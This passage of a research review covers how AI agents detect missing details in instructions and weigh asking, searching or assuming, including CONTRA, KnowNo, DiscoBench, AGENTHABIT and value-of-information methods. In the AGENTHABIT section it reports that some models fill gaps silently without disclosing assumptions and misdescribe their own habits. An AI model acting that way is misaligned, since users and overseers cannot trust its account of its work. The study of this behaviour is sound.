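After the checks, the model chooses one question at a time based on the user's earlier answers, and may stop at any point. In the experiments, it could ask at most five questions per task.

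Fang and colleagues tested four methods on ClarifyCodeBench's 419 incomplete puzzles and 80 complete ones. Precision is the share of a method's questions that matched a missing detail the method had not yet covered, and recall is the share of missing details it asked about. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are high. The table gives averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

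| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to ask or write code | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Separate agent to check for gaps | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

CONTRA had the highest F1 score with all four models, from 35.4% with GPT-5-mini to 50.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It still missed 62% of the omitted details on average, and more than half of its questions did not match a new omitted detail.

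The behaviour check contributed less than its prominence in the method suggests. Removing it from the GPT-5-mini version lowered F1 by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for removing the check for answers already in the instruction and 8.7 for removing the final selection of questions. Much of the improvement therefore came from recognising what the instruction already answers and limiting which questions to ask.

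Finding more gaps also produced few extra correct programs. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA raised recall from 15.1% with a plain prompt to 36.7%, but the share of incomplete puzzles the model solved rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. The model may have guessed many of the missing details correctly. It may also have seen the original puzzles in training, a risk that Fang and colleagues acknowledge when describing the benchmark.

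Some of the deleted details may not have been needed. One puzzle starts with a stack of 100 cards and allows at most 100 steps, each of which adds or removes a card. The deleted sentence guaranteed that there would always be a card to remove. The benchmark counts this deletion as a gap, although the remaining numbers imply the same guarantee. A careful agent would have no reason to ask about it, and its recall would fall as a result.

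CONTRA needs at least six programs for every question that reaches the behaviour check. A faster version, CONTRA-Flash, first picks a question to ask and only then checks it. This cut the number of checks by 65.7% to 96.0%. F1 changed by at most 1.8 points with three of the models, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 50.5% to 35.7%, below the score of a plain prompt.

Fang and colleagues also built a plugin for the coding harness Claude Code that looks for silent assumptions after the agent has finished. One part extracts decisions from the agent's report, while another reviews the instruction and the changed code without access to that report. On 40 small tasks from real projects, 116 of the 262 decisions the plugin listed came only from the independent review. In a single demonstration, the agent took 40 seconds and $0.47 to write the code, and the plugin added 105 seconds and $0.23. The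 review comes too late to prevent wasted work, but it can catch a wrong choice before more code depends on it.

### Giving detection to a separate agent

A coding agent has to find gaps in its instructions while it reads files, writes code and runs tests. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) argues that current agents are largely optimised to carry out tasks on their own, and therefore gives the job of finding gaps to a second agent. This agent, which Fang and colleagues call an intent agent, reviews what the coding agent proposes to do and asks for clarification when something is missing.

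Edwards and Schuster tested the design on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real software projects. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands harness, the two-agent system resolved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. They report that the two-agent system closed the performance gap with agents given complete instructions.

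The system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones, so it was not asking at a fixed rate. This is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that it detects missing information, because a task's complexity does not determine whether its description is complete.

The March 2026 version of *Ask or Assume?* reports the 8.2-point gain. The abstract of a later revision still gives 69.4%, but it omits the single-agent figure and the model's name, and it describes the results as covering both proprietary and open-weight models. The abstract therefore doesn't show how much each model gained.

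The design helped less on ClarifyCodeBench, where Fang and colleagues used it as a baseline on short puzzles instead of software projects. It raised average recall from 19.3% to 23.6% but lowered precision from 41.6% to 33.0%. A puzzle fits on one page, so the first agent misses little that a second agent could catch. In a large project, the coding agent has much more to distract it.

A trained classifier would take less compute than a second agent, which adds model calls throughout the task. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) describes a coding assistant in which a classifier flags unclear requests and a second model writes the questions, while clear requests go straight to code generation. But a classifier that reads only the request may flag details as missing when they are already in the project's files.

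### Misleading disagreement and misleading agreement

Sampled programs can differ because the model is weak. If one of the ten sales programs drops the last sale of each day through a coding error, ClarifyGPT counts the difference as ambiguity and may question the user about a clear instruction. With GPT-5-mini, only 13.6% of its questions on ClarifyCodeBench matched a missing detail it had not yet covered. Factual questions have the same problem. A model that does not know when a battle took place may give five different years, and the user cannot fix that by clarifying the question.

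CONTRA's rule that two of three programs must agree removes many isolated errors, but not errors that the model makes repeatedly. Sampling more programs would take more compute without fixing this.

Programs can also agree because they share the same wrong default. If the sales database stores its timestamps in UTC, all ten programs may use UTC. The entropy is then 0, so ClarifyGPT treats the instruction as clear and never asks about the time zone. This could be one reason ClarifyGPT's recall varied between models, from 37.4% with GPT-5-mini to 17.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

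Tang, Tomov and colleagues explain this failure in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) by distinguishing two kinds of ambiguity. World ambiguity is the number of correct answers a question allows, and model ambiguity is the number of those answers a particular model can give. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has at least two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film can answer only "Johansson", so sampling it a hundred times would not produce "Holloway".

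To estimate which answers a model has available, the researchers ask it several times to list all plausible ones. For each answer, the model rewrites the question so that only that answer fits, for example by adding "in the 2016 film". The model then answers the rewritten question several times, and the researchers keep the original answer if the model reliably gives it again. This method recovered the available answers better than the alternatives in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. The check removes many false candidates, but it cannot add an answer that the model never listed.

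Tang and colleagues suggest that a model should decline if it has no answer, reply if it has one, and ask if it has several. The rule works poorly when the user means something the model does not know. Someone who meant the 1967 film would get "Scarlett Johansson" without any warning. They acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings that a model can recognise but cannot answer. An agent should consider these readings too, because it can ask which time zone the company uses without knowing the answer.

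CONTRA partly addresses shared defaults by listing questions before it writes any programs. A question about time zones leads the model to write some programs that use local time, even if it would otherwise always choose UTC, so the programs differ. This works only if the model generates that question. Sampling from a second model can help too, because *Clarity Is Not Assumed* found that ambiguity also makes different models' programs diverge. Both models could still choose a default as common as UTC, which would leave the ambiguity undetected.

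## Finding the work that can go ahead without an answer

An agent that notices an open question about its task can immediately do the work that doesn't depend on the answer and leave the rest until it has one. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, used a pie to illustrate this in an interview on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. The example comes from *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Shah, Freire and colleagues.

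### A pie with an unknown filling

A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and the robot's guess would probably be wrong. The crust is the same for all three, though, so the robot can make it first and ask Alice which filling she wants when she comes home.

The paper treats this as an assistance game, a mathematical model of a helper that does not know exactly what the other person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined such a game for a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but the robot does not know at the start what that is. The robot assigns a probability to each thing the human might want and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. Asking a question is an action, like rolling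 out dough, so a single plan can include both.

We can use invented numbers to show why the crust should come first. Suppose the three fillings are equally likely. Alice values the right pie at 10 points and a wrong one at 0, and she loses 0.05 points for each minute she waits after getting home at 6 p.m. The crust takes 40 minutes to make and the rest of the pie takes an hour.

- If the robot guesses a filling and finishes before she arrives, the expected value is 10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3 points.
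- If it waits for Alice and then makes the whole pie, she eats at 7:40, for 10 − 100 × 0.05 = 5 points.
- If it makes the crust first and then asks, she eats at 7:00, for 10 − 60 × 0.05 = 7 points.

Making the crust first is better than waiting whatever the probabilities are, because Alice gets the same pie 40 minutes sooner. Whether it is better than guessing depends on the probabilities. If the robot were 80% sure that Alice wanted apple, guessing would be worth 8 points, and the robot should bake the apple pie without waiting for an answer.

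The paper contrasts assistance with reward learning, in which one module works out what the human wants and another acts on the result. The second module cannot ask questions, so the robot cannot plan to make the crust now and ask about the filling later. It has to settle the filling before it starts or act on its best guess. Shah's distinction is about how a finished system behaves, and he says developers could use human feedback to train either kind.

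Planning the questions and the work together also reduces pointless questions. Shah imagines a household robot that asks what colour Alice would paint her house and where she would hide if aliens landed. Both answers are part of what she wants, so asking helps a module that only learns her preferences. A robot that plans its questions along with its work can skip both, because neither answer would affect anything it is likely to do.

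The robot can also learn by working alongside the human. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a cooking game in which the human knows the recipe but cannot tell the robot. At each step, each of them can prepare one unit of an ingredient. The robot can respond to what the human prepares instead of waiting until it knows the recipe.

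Shah told TalkRL that the paper works out what an optimal agent would do and leaves aside how to build one. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) said that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) has since presented what it calls the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. None of this implies that a language model will recognize on its own that it can make the crust before it has an answer.

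### A procedure for dividing a task

The pie example suggests a procedure that a developer could give a language model agent. The proposal is not based on an experiment, but each step follows from the example or from a way the example could go wrong.

1. **List the plausible readings.** For each open point, the agent writes down the answers the user might give.
2. **Draft a short plan for each reading.** The plan names each step and what the step needs as input.
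3. **Keep the steps that all the plans share.** A step qualifies only if it is the same in every plan and none of its inputs depends on the answer.
4. **Check that each of those steps can be undone.** The user may want something that is not on the list.
5. **Isolate the open point.** The agent puts the decision in one place, such as a setting, so that the answer changes as little of the work as possible.

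The condition on inputs in step 3 matters because a step can appear in every plan and still have to wait. Every version of the sales report ends with an e-mail to the managers, but the agent cannot send the e-mail until it has the daily totals.

The sales report has at least two open points. The business day could follow UTC, New York time or each shop's own clock, and the totals could include or exclude refunded orders. The table shows how each point affects the main steps.

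| Step | Does the time zone matter? | Does the treatment of refunds matter? | What the agent can do before a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sales records with their full timestamps | No | No | Do it |
| Remove duplicate records by order number | No | No | Do it, in the copy |
| Match refunds to purchases | No | Yes, the report may not need it | Do it if it is cheap |
| Assign each sale to a business day | Yes | No | Write the code, with the time-zone rule as a setting |
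| Add up each day's sales | Yes | Yes | Write the code but hold back the totals |
| Lay out the page | No | No | Do it with sample figures |
| E-mail the report to the managers | Yes | Yes | Wait |

Checking each open point separately saves a lot of planning. Five open points with three possible answers each produce 243 combinations, but only 15 individual answers. But separate checks can miss open points that affect each other. For example, whether a refund counts on the day of the purchase or the day of the refund matters only if the report subtracts refunds.

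A step can be independent of one open question but not another. Matching refunds to purchases gives the same result in any time zone, so an agent that is waiting only for the time zone can safely do it. If the agent is also waiting to hear about refunds, the matching may turn out to be unnecessary. Going ahead is still reasonable here because the matching takes only a little computing time, but it would be a poor choice if the matching took a day.

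Checking whether a step can be undone often changes how the agent should do it. Deleting duplicates from the live sales database is risky, even if every reading of the instructions calls for a list without them, because another program may rely on the extra records. Deleting them from a copy gives the report the same list, and the agent can make a fresh copy if the deletion turns out to be wrong.

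An agent can prepare every version of a step instead of waiting for an answer if each version takes little time and material. For example, it can calculate Monday's sales under all three time-zone rules in seconds and show the user how much the totals differ. Preparing extra versions makes less sense the more time or material each one takes. Baking three pies would give Alice her choice at 6 p.m., but two would go to waste.

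Yang and colleagues' method for cloud infrastructure already does part of this comparison. The parts that all its draft configurations share may not depend on the user's answer, so an agent could finish writing them while the user considers the question, though it should not create the servers yet.

### Guesses hidden in shared steps

A step that looks the same in every plan can still contain a guess. In the sales report, removing duplicates can depend on the time zone if the agent treats two records with the same customer, amount and date as duplicates. Suppose a New York customer pays $20 at 6:30 p.m. on a Monday in winter and another $20 at 7:30 p.m. If the agent is using New York time, both sales fall on Monday and it would delete one of them. In UTC the second sale falls on Tuesday, so it would keep both. Correcting the time-zone setting later would not bring back a deleted sale.

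The setting itself can assume something about the user's answer. A setting that holds the name of one time zone works for UTC or New York time, but not for "each shop's own clock". If the user gives that answer, the agent has to redesign code that was supposed to need only a one-line change. A rule that looks up the time zone for each sale works for all three answers, because it can return the same zone every time if the user wants only one.

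Discarding information is especially risky. An agent might store only hourly totals in UTC to save space. It could still regroup them into local days for shops in New York or Los Angeles, whose clocks differ from UTC by whole hours, but not for a shop in India, which is five and a half hours ahead. If it stored only daily totals, it could not regroup them for any of these shops. Keeping the original timestamps until the question is answered avoids the problem.

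Even with the pie, the robot assumes that Alice wants an ordinary wheat crust, because it listed only the filling as undecided. If she has invited a friend who cannot eat wheat, the robot has done 40 minutes of work on the wrong thing.

Language models are likely to make this mistake because one model usually drafts all the plans, so the plans can share a wrong default, as the sampled programs did. For example, ten plans may all store dates in UTC, and the agent would then classify "store the date" as work that doesn't depend on the user's answer. Agreement between drafts is therefore weak evidence that a step is safe to take before the user answers.

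The agent can get better evidence that a step doesn't depend on the answer by running it once with UTC and once with the shops' own clocks, then comparing the outputs. If they differ, the step has to wait or needs a different method. Fang and colleagues use much the same check in CONTRA to decide whether a question is worth asking. Running the duplicate removal both ways would expose the missing $20 sale if the data included one like it. The check would miss the problem with the crust unless the robot thought to vary the flour.

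### Acting when one option survives

An agent also needs to decide how sure it must be before it treats a step as clear. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposes a numerical rule for this, called KnowNo. In the paper's main example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
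2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the system reads off the probability it gives each letter.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose from the surviving options. The person stops the robot if the right option is missing, or supplies the right action if the answer is E.

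The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers to decide how many options to keep. The developers collect *N* scenarios and record the right option for each. They then calculate a score for each scenario by subtracting the probability that the model gave to the right option from 1. A high score means that the model did not expect the right answer. If the developers will accept a failure rate of ε, they put the scores in order from smallest to largest and pick the one at position

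*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call that score *q*. The threshold is 1 − *q*.

Suppose the developers have nine past scenarios and a target success rate of 80%, so ε is 0.2. The model gave the right options probabilities of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.35 and 0.12. The scores are therefore 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.26, 0.34, 0.48, 0.65 and 0.88. Since *k* = 10 × 0.8 = 8, the developers take the eighth score, 0.65, which gives a threshold of 0.35.

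When the robot hears the instruction about the bowl, the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.50, the metal bowl 0.38, and the other three options a total of 0.12. Two options reach 0.35, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the plastic bowl were the only one on the counter and had a probability of 0.82, it would be the only option to reach 0.35, and the robot would go ahead. The robot would also ask if no option reached 0.35.

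The rule works because a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With nine old scores, the new one has ten possible positions, and in eight of them it is no higher than 0.65. The rule therefore keeps the right option in at least 80% of new scenarios, on average. If the person always answers correctly, the robot can fail only when the rule has removed the right option, so its success rate is also at least 80%.

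An unlucky set of nine scenarios could still produce a bad threshold. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks. They also calibrated to a stricter level than the target, about 89% for a target of 85%, so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

Tasks with several steps need more care, because a robot that got each of ten steps right 85% of the time would complete the whole task only about 20% of the time if the steps were independent. The researchers therefore calibrate on whole tasks, so that the guarantee covers the entire task. They score each task by the step where the model gave the right option its lowest probability, and the robot uses the resulting threshold at every step.

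The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- New tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks.
- The person answers faithfully.
- The text that the model reads describes everything relevant in the scene.
- The robot can carry out the steps it chooses.

The model does not have to judge its own confidence well. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured options D and E for no good reason, but with the rule it still reached the target by asking for help more often, in 86% of the kitchen scenarios compared with 67% for Google's PaLM-2L.

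In the kitchen trials, which had a target of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%, presumably because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, contrary to the method's assumption. A robot that never asked for help chose a correct plan in 62% of trials and completed the task in 51%. In another experiment, with a target of 75%, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes. It completed the task in 74% of trials when it could ask for help and 38% when it couldn't. When it could ask, it did so at least once in 92% of trials, which most people would find tiresome. With a simpler rule that matched this planning success, the arm asked in every trial.

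KnowNo lets an agent do some independent work before it asks. In the sales report, the agent would remove duplicates because only one option reached the threshold, and stop to ask when both "group by UTC day" and "group by New York day" did. However, with KnowNo the agent considers only the next step and does not reorder the plan. If grouping the sales came before the page layout, it would ask about time zones before doing the layout. Combining KnowNo with the procedure above would let the agent do the independent steps first.

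The assumption that tasks are familiar is harder to meet for software agents than for a robot at one kitchen counter. If developers calibrate a threshold on sales reports, the guarantee doesn't extend to work on cloud infrastructure. The guarantee also holds only on average across tasks. If the model gives UTC a probability of 0.95 because most programs use it, the agent will go ahead without asking, even at a company whose managers all use New York time.

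### What search agents do at an ambiguous step

There is very little direct evidence on whether language model agents divide their work this way unless a procedure makes them. KnowNo's experiments measure whether the robot chose the right action and how often it needed help. Two benchmarks from 2026 record when agents ask, but neither measures whether an agent first completed the steps that did not depend on the answer. A direct test would use tasks whose independent steps researchers already know, delay the reply to the agent's question, and count how many of those steps the agent completed while waiting and how many it later had to redo.

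*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng et al., 2026) comes closest to observing the decision as it happens. Its benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 search tasks containing 463 ambiguous points. Each task is a chain of smaller questions, called checkpoints, and at each one the agent can search the web, ask the user or answer. Some checkpoints have a clear answer. Others don't, because several candidates fit the description, there are versions from different dates, the standard for comparison is unstated or the question contains a factual error. If the agent asks about the ambiguity, a simulated user gives it a prepared clue that identifies the right candidate.

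When the models were not warned about ambiguity, the best of the 11, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the tasks correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39.8%. On unambiguous versions of the questions, Gemini scored 81.0% and Doubao scored 71.4%, so most of the difficulty did not come from searching. Doubao asked an average of 0.84 questions per task, although the tasks averaged 2.2 ambiguous points. Some runs may never have reached the later points.

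A prompt that warned of possible ambiguity raised average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7% across the ten models with results for both prompts. Gemini improved to 53.1%, the highest score with either prompt, while Claude Opus 4.7 slipped to 38.9% even though it asked nearly twice as many questions.

The most useful result for dividing work is about whether the agent searches or asks first. The researchers sorted nine models' attempts at 146 ambiguous checkpoints by what the agent did.

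| What the agent did | Average share of checkpoints passed |
|---|---|
| Guessed directly | 56.5% |
| Searched heavily, then guessed | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |

An agent can often search before asking, because the search doesn't depend on the user's answer. The agent needs to know the candidates whichever one the user has in mind, and finding them lets it ask a more specific question. Tao and colleagues suggest that agents that kept searching had often noticed several candidates but did not ask which one the user meant.

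The table does not prove that extra searching does harm. The agents chose their own behaviour, and they may have searched longest at the hardest checkpoints. The 93.4% also depends on a simulated user who always has a helpful clue, whereas a real user may have forgotten the detail or never known it.

DiscoBench also gives an agent little to do after an ambiguous point until the ambiguity is resolved. Its questions form a chain, so an agent that does not know which film the user means cannot look up the director's birthplace. The sales report has branches, so an agent can continue with the page layout while the daily totals wait for an answer. Performance on DiscoBench therefore might not predict how well an agent divides a branching task, including whether it thinks to work on the layout.

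### Asking before or after the first answer

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, such as travel planning and household advice. Each model attempted every task three times with a simulated user. A language model then labelled the runs on 23 aspects of behaviour, including whether the agent asked questions only before its first substantial answer, only after it, both, or never.

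In one example, a parent wants to limit a child's tablet use automatically. Claude asks which device the child has before giving instructions. GPT gives instructions for several devices without asking, which is the same approach as calculating the sales totals under every time zone. This approach suits a parent who wants an answer at once, as long as the extra instructions are short.

These labels show only roughly how agents divide work. "Before only" can describe an agent that asks in its opening message or one that first completes all the independent work. An agent labeled "after only" may have delivered a complete guess and then checked whether it was right. A separate set of labels describes how agents handle missing information. One of these is for agents that ask and hold back any answer that depends on the reply, but it also fits an agent that does nothing while it waits.

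When information was missing, most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, though some of the smaller ones did not. Qwen's and Google's models more often filled the gap without asking or mentioning it. Song and colleagues point out that a traveller who relies on public transport might book a room based on a plan with the unstated assumption that they have a car.

Watching a model work is a more reliable way to learn its habits than asking it about them. Four open-weight models, GPT-OSS 120B and three versions of Google's Gemma 4, answered a questionnaire about when they usually ask the user for information. None picked the timing it used most often in the tasks.

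A simple instruction also doesn't reliably change the habit. The researchers told two Gemma models to handle missing information in the way that each did least often. That behaviour rose from 1.6% to 11.6% of the labels for the 31-billion-parameter model and stayed at 1.6% for the 12-billion-parameter one. Telling the larger model to decorate its answers with symbols throughout, however, raised that behaviour's share from 16.5% to 98.4%. The Ask-when-Needed prompt for tool calls was far more effective, perhaps because it made the model check each call for missing values. An instruction to divide a task would probably have to be just as specific and make the agent list the open points each step depends on before it starts.

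## Choosing between looking it up, asking and assuming

KnowNo asks for help whenever it cannot narrow its options to one, regardless of how serious a mistake would be. An agent that followed this rule would ask about the time zone as readily for a rough draft as for a tax return. A better rule would also weigh how serious a mistake would be against the effort of finding out.

### What an answer is worth

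Decision theorists worked out a rule for when to seek information in the 1960s. An agent should spend its own time or the user's on getting information only if it expects the benefit to outweigh the time spent. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes how a computer receptionist can use this rule to choose its questions.

Let *b*(θ) be the probability that the user wants θ, and let *U*(θ, *a*) measure how well action *a* turns out in that case. An agent that acts now has to pick the one action with the best average result, but an agent that learns θ first can pick the best action for each θ. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference:

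EVPI = Σ *b*(θ) maxₐ *U*(θ, *a*) − maxₐ Σ *b*(θ) *U*(θ, *a*).

Both sums run over everything the user might want. EVPI can't be negative, because an agent that knows the answer can still do whatever it would have done without it. It is zero if the same action is best in every case. EVPI is the most any question could be worth, and most questions bring less than perfect information.

To apply this to the sales report, suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong time zone causes 60 minutes of rework, a question takes 5 minutes, and a 1-minute search of the project finds the answer half the time. If the agent is 80% sure that the company uses New York time, the expected rework from assuming so is 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes. A reliable answer would prevent all of that rework, so EVPI is also 12 minutes and a 5-minute question is worth asking. Searching first is better because it takes 1 minute, plus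 a 5-minute question half the time, for an average of 3.5 minutes.

The table gives the expected cost in minutes. The last column changes the cost of a mistake from 60 minutes to 2,000.

| What the agent does | 80% sure | 95% sure | 98% sure | 95% sure, costlier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume | 12 | 3 | 1.2 | 100 |
| Ask | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Look it up, and ask if that fails | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
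| Look it up, and assume if that fails | 7 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 51 |

When an agent is 95% confident in its assumption, it loses the least time on average by searching first and assuming only if the search fails, because the search halves the risk of a mistake. Assuming without searching is the next best option, ahead of asking right away or asking after a failed search. Above about 96.7% confidence, even a one-minute search takes more time than it saves.

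If the agent can only ask or assume, the rule simplifies to asking when its confidence is below 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the loss from asking a question and *L* is the loss from a mistake. In this example the threshold is 1 − 5/60, or about 91.7%.

The wording of a question affects its value. Suppose the remaining 20% is split between UTC (12%) and each shop's own clock (8%). Asking "Which time zone should the report use?" removes the whole 12-minute loss. If the agent asks "Should the report use New York time?" instead, it still has to guess when the answer is no. It would then choose UTC and be wrong 40% of the time. That leaves an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.4 × 60 = 4.8 minutes, so this question saves only 7.2 minutes.

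A search can also return a wrong answer. Last year's report may use New York time even though the company has since switched to local time. If one in ten successful searches gave a wrong answer, searching and then asking would add another 0.5 × 0.1 × 60 = 3 minutes, for a total of 6.5, so the agent would do better to ask straight away.

The estimate of 60 minutes of rework applies only if somebody notices the mistake soon. If the agent doesn't disclose its assumption, managers might rely on the wrong totals for months, and the expected harm from the same guess would be much greater.

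An agent can also make mistakes quicker to fix. If it keeps the time-zone rule as a setting, a correction might take 2 minutes instead of 60. At 80% confidence, the expected correction time would fall to 0.4 minutes, less than a search would take. Stating an assumption and going ahead is then the best choice, even though the agent is no surer about the time zone.

### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

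Suppose the agent plans to delete the original sales records once it has the daily totals, and rebuilding the records from receipts would take 2,000 minutes. Assuming at 95% confidence would now lose an average of 100 minutes (last column of the table), and the confidence needed to justify assuming instead of asking rises from 91.7% to 99.75%. An agent would need a very good record of estimating its own accuracy before anyone should trust it to tell 99.75% from 99%.

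Here the agent can avoid the problem by keeping the records. More generally, it can do the reversible work on a stated assumption and ask before the step it cannot undo. If the records could not be restored, minutes would be a poor measure of the loss, and a rule that always requires confirmation would make more sense than a calculation.

The agents in the DevOps benchmark showed little sign of weighing losses this way.

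### Estimating the value with a language model

The sales report example starts with known probabilities and costs, which an agent rarely has. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use a language model to estimate them. Their method, REVOIR, treats a conversation as an assistance game, like the pie example. At each turn it goes through these steps:

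1. The model writes several guesses about what the user wants and rates how well each one fits the conversation so far. The ratings serve as probabilities.
2. The model drafts an answer or action and scores it against each guess. The weighted average of the scores estimates the value of acting now.
3. The model writes several possible questions. For each, it simulates the reply of a user who wants one of the things on the list.
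4. The model updates its ratings to fit the simulated reply, drafts a new action and scores that. The average score, minus the cost of the question and the reply, estimates the value of asking.
5. The agent asks the best question if asking is worth more than acting now. Otherwise it acts.

For the sales report, the guesses might be New York time, UTC and each shop's local time. A question about time zones would score well because the simulated replies would lead to different totals. A method that scores questions only by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user could also give high scores to questions irrelevant to the report.

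Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions drawn from AmbigQA. A simulated user had access to the correct reading of each question, and GPT-4o mini scored the final answers. The researchers compared both with human judgements, which matched the simulated user's decisions on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases and GPT-4o mini's scoring in 41 of 57.

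When the first answer ended the conversation, REVOIR scored higher than a standard prompt that alternates reasoning with actions. A version that chose questions to reduce uncertainty and one that asked until its uncertainty fell below a limit both scored about as well as REVOIR. With GPT-5.4 mini, though, they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

More reasoning did not have the same effect. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 mini the standard prompt and set its reasoning effort above "low", it asked very few questions, and its scores improved only slightly and unevenly. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to write a better answer, not to consider whether it needed to ask.

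In this comparison, REVOIR penalized a message only if it exceeded a word limit, which was 100 words for the agent and 50 for the user. An ordinary one-sentence question and a short reply carried no penalty. REVOIR asked fewer questions mostly because it expected little benefit from the ones it skipped, so the result is weak evidence of how well it accounts for a busy user's time.

The second test, ADAPT, simulates cooking in a household with more than 230 objects. The user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and the score is the share of these preferences the agent satisfies. All the methods used Llama 3.1 70B. Without examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 49.5% of new users' preferences, almost as many as an agent that always asked, with roughly one eleventh as many questions. With examples, it reached 56.0%. A model that other researchers had trained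 to ask useful questions reached about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that REVOIR does not yet fully support mixing questions with actions that leave the task unfinished, which is an important limitation for agents that could work while they wait. In the cooking test, it asked all its questions before committing to a plan. It could work out that the filling was worth asking about, but it could not plan to make the crust first. The researchers have not yet tested it with real users.

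### Missing values in a tool call

REVOIR has to rate guesses written in ordinary language. Tool calls are more structured, because each tool lists the inputs it needs and often the possible choices for each. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) uses this structure to calculate the value of asking a question. In one example, the user asks the agent to call "Alex from work". If the user knows two people called Alex and only one has a work number, the agent has no reason to ask which one. But if the user asks it to text Maya, who has two numbers, either number could be the right one.

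One method gives a value a probability of 1 if the user has stated it. If the value is missing and has *n* possible choices, each choice gets 1/*n*. An open-ended value, such as free text, gets a number close to zero. The method multiplies these probabilities to score each complete tool call. It then rates each question by how much the answer would raise the score of the best call, on average.

Suppose a call to a reporting tool must specify one of three time-zone rules and whether to include refunds. The user has specified neither, so each of the six possible calls has a probability of 1/6. An answer about the time zone leaves two possible calls and raises the probability of each by 1/3, to 1/2. An answer about refunds leaves three and raises the probability of each by only 1/6, to 1/3, so the agent should ask about the time zone first. In the earlier entropy example, refunds came first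 because the sampled programs were most evenly split on them.

This calculation doesn't require the model to estimate how likely each choice is, but it makes strong assumptions. It treats UTC and local time as equally likely, even if a shopkeeper would almost certainly want local time. It assumes that the values are independent, although a user who wants New York time probably wants totals in dollars too. It also treats every wrong call as equally bad, so a mislabelled column matters as much as a payment to the wrong person.

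The agent scores each question by its value minus a penalty for repetition. The penalty is zero for the first question about a detail and grows with the number of earlier questions about it. The agent stops asking when the best question's score falls below a set fraction of the agent's confidence in the best tool call. The penalty helps to prevent the agent from asking about Maya's number twice, but it doesn't account for how busy the user is.

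Even so, the method did well in tests with simulated users on tasks including editing documents, trading shares and booking travel. In the version published in 2026, Suri and colleagues report that it raised coverage of ambiguous tasks by 7–39% compared with strong alternatives, while asking 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions.

### Putting a price on the user's effort

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a fixed penalty for every question. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the penalty, and acts once no question's value exceeds the penalty. A language model estimates how likely each possible answer is and how that answer would change the agent's beliefs.

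In one test, the agent played a version of Twenty Questions with two sets of stakes. It earned 1 point for identifying one of 100 animals and 10 points for diagnosing one of 15 diseases from a conversation between a doctor and a patient. The penalty for each question was the same in both games. In one reported example, the agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a rule based only on confidence would have stopped. This was sensible because a correct diagnosis earned ten times as many points.

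The researchers varied the penalty for asking a question and compared the value-of-information method with the best rival setting at each penalty. This favored the rivals because, unlike the value-of-information method, they were tuned for each penalty. The scores below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, after subtracting the penalties for its questions.

| Price of a question | Best rival rule | Rival's score | Value of information |
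|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
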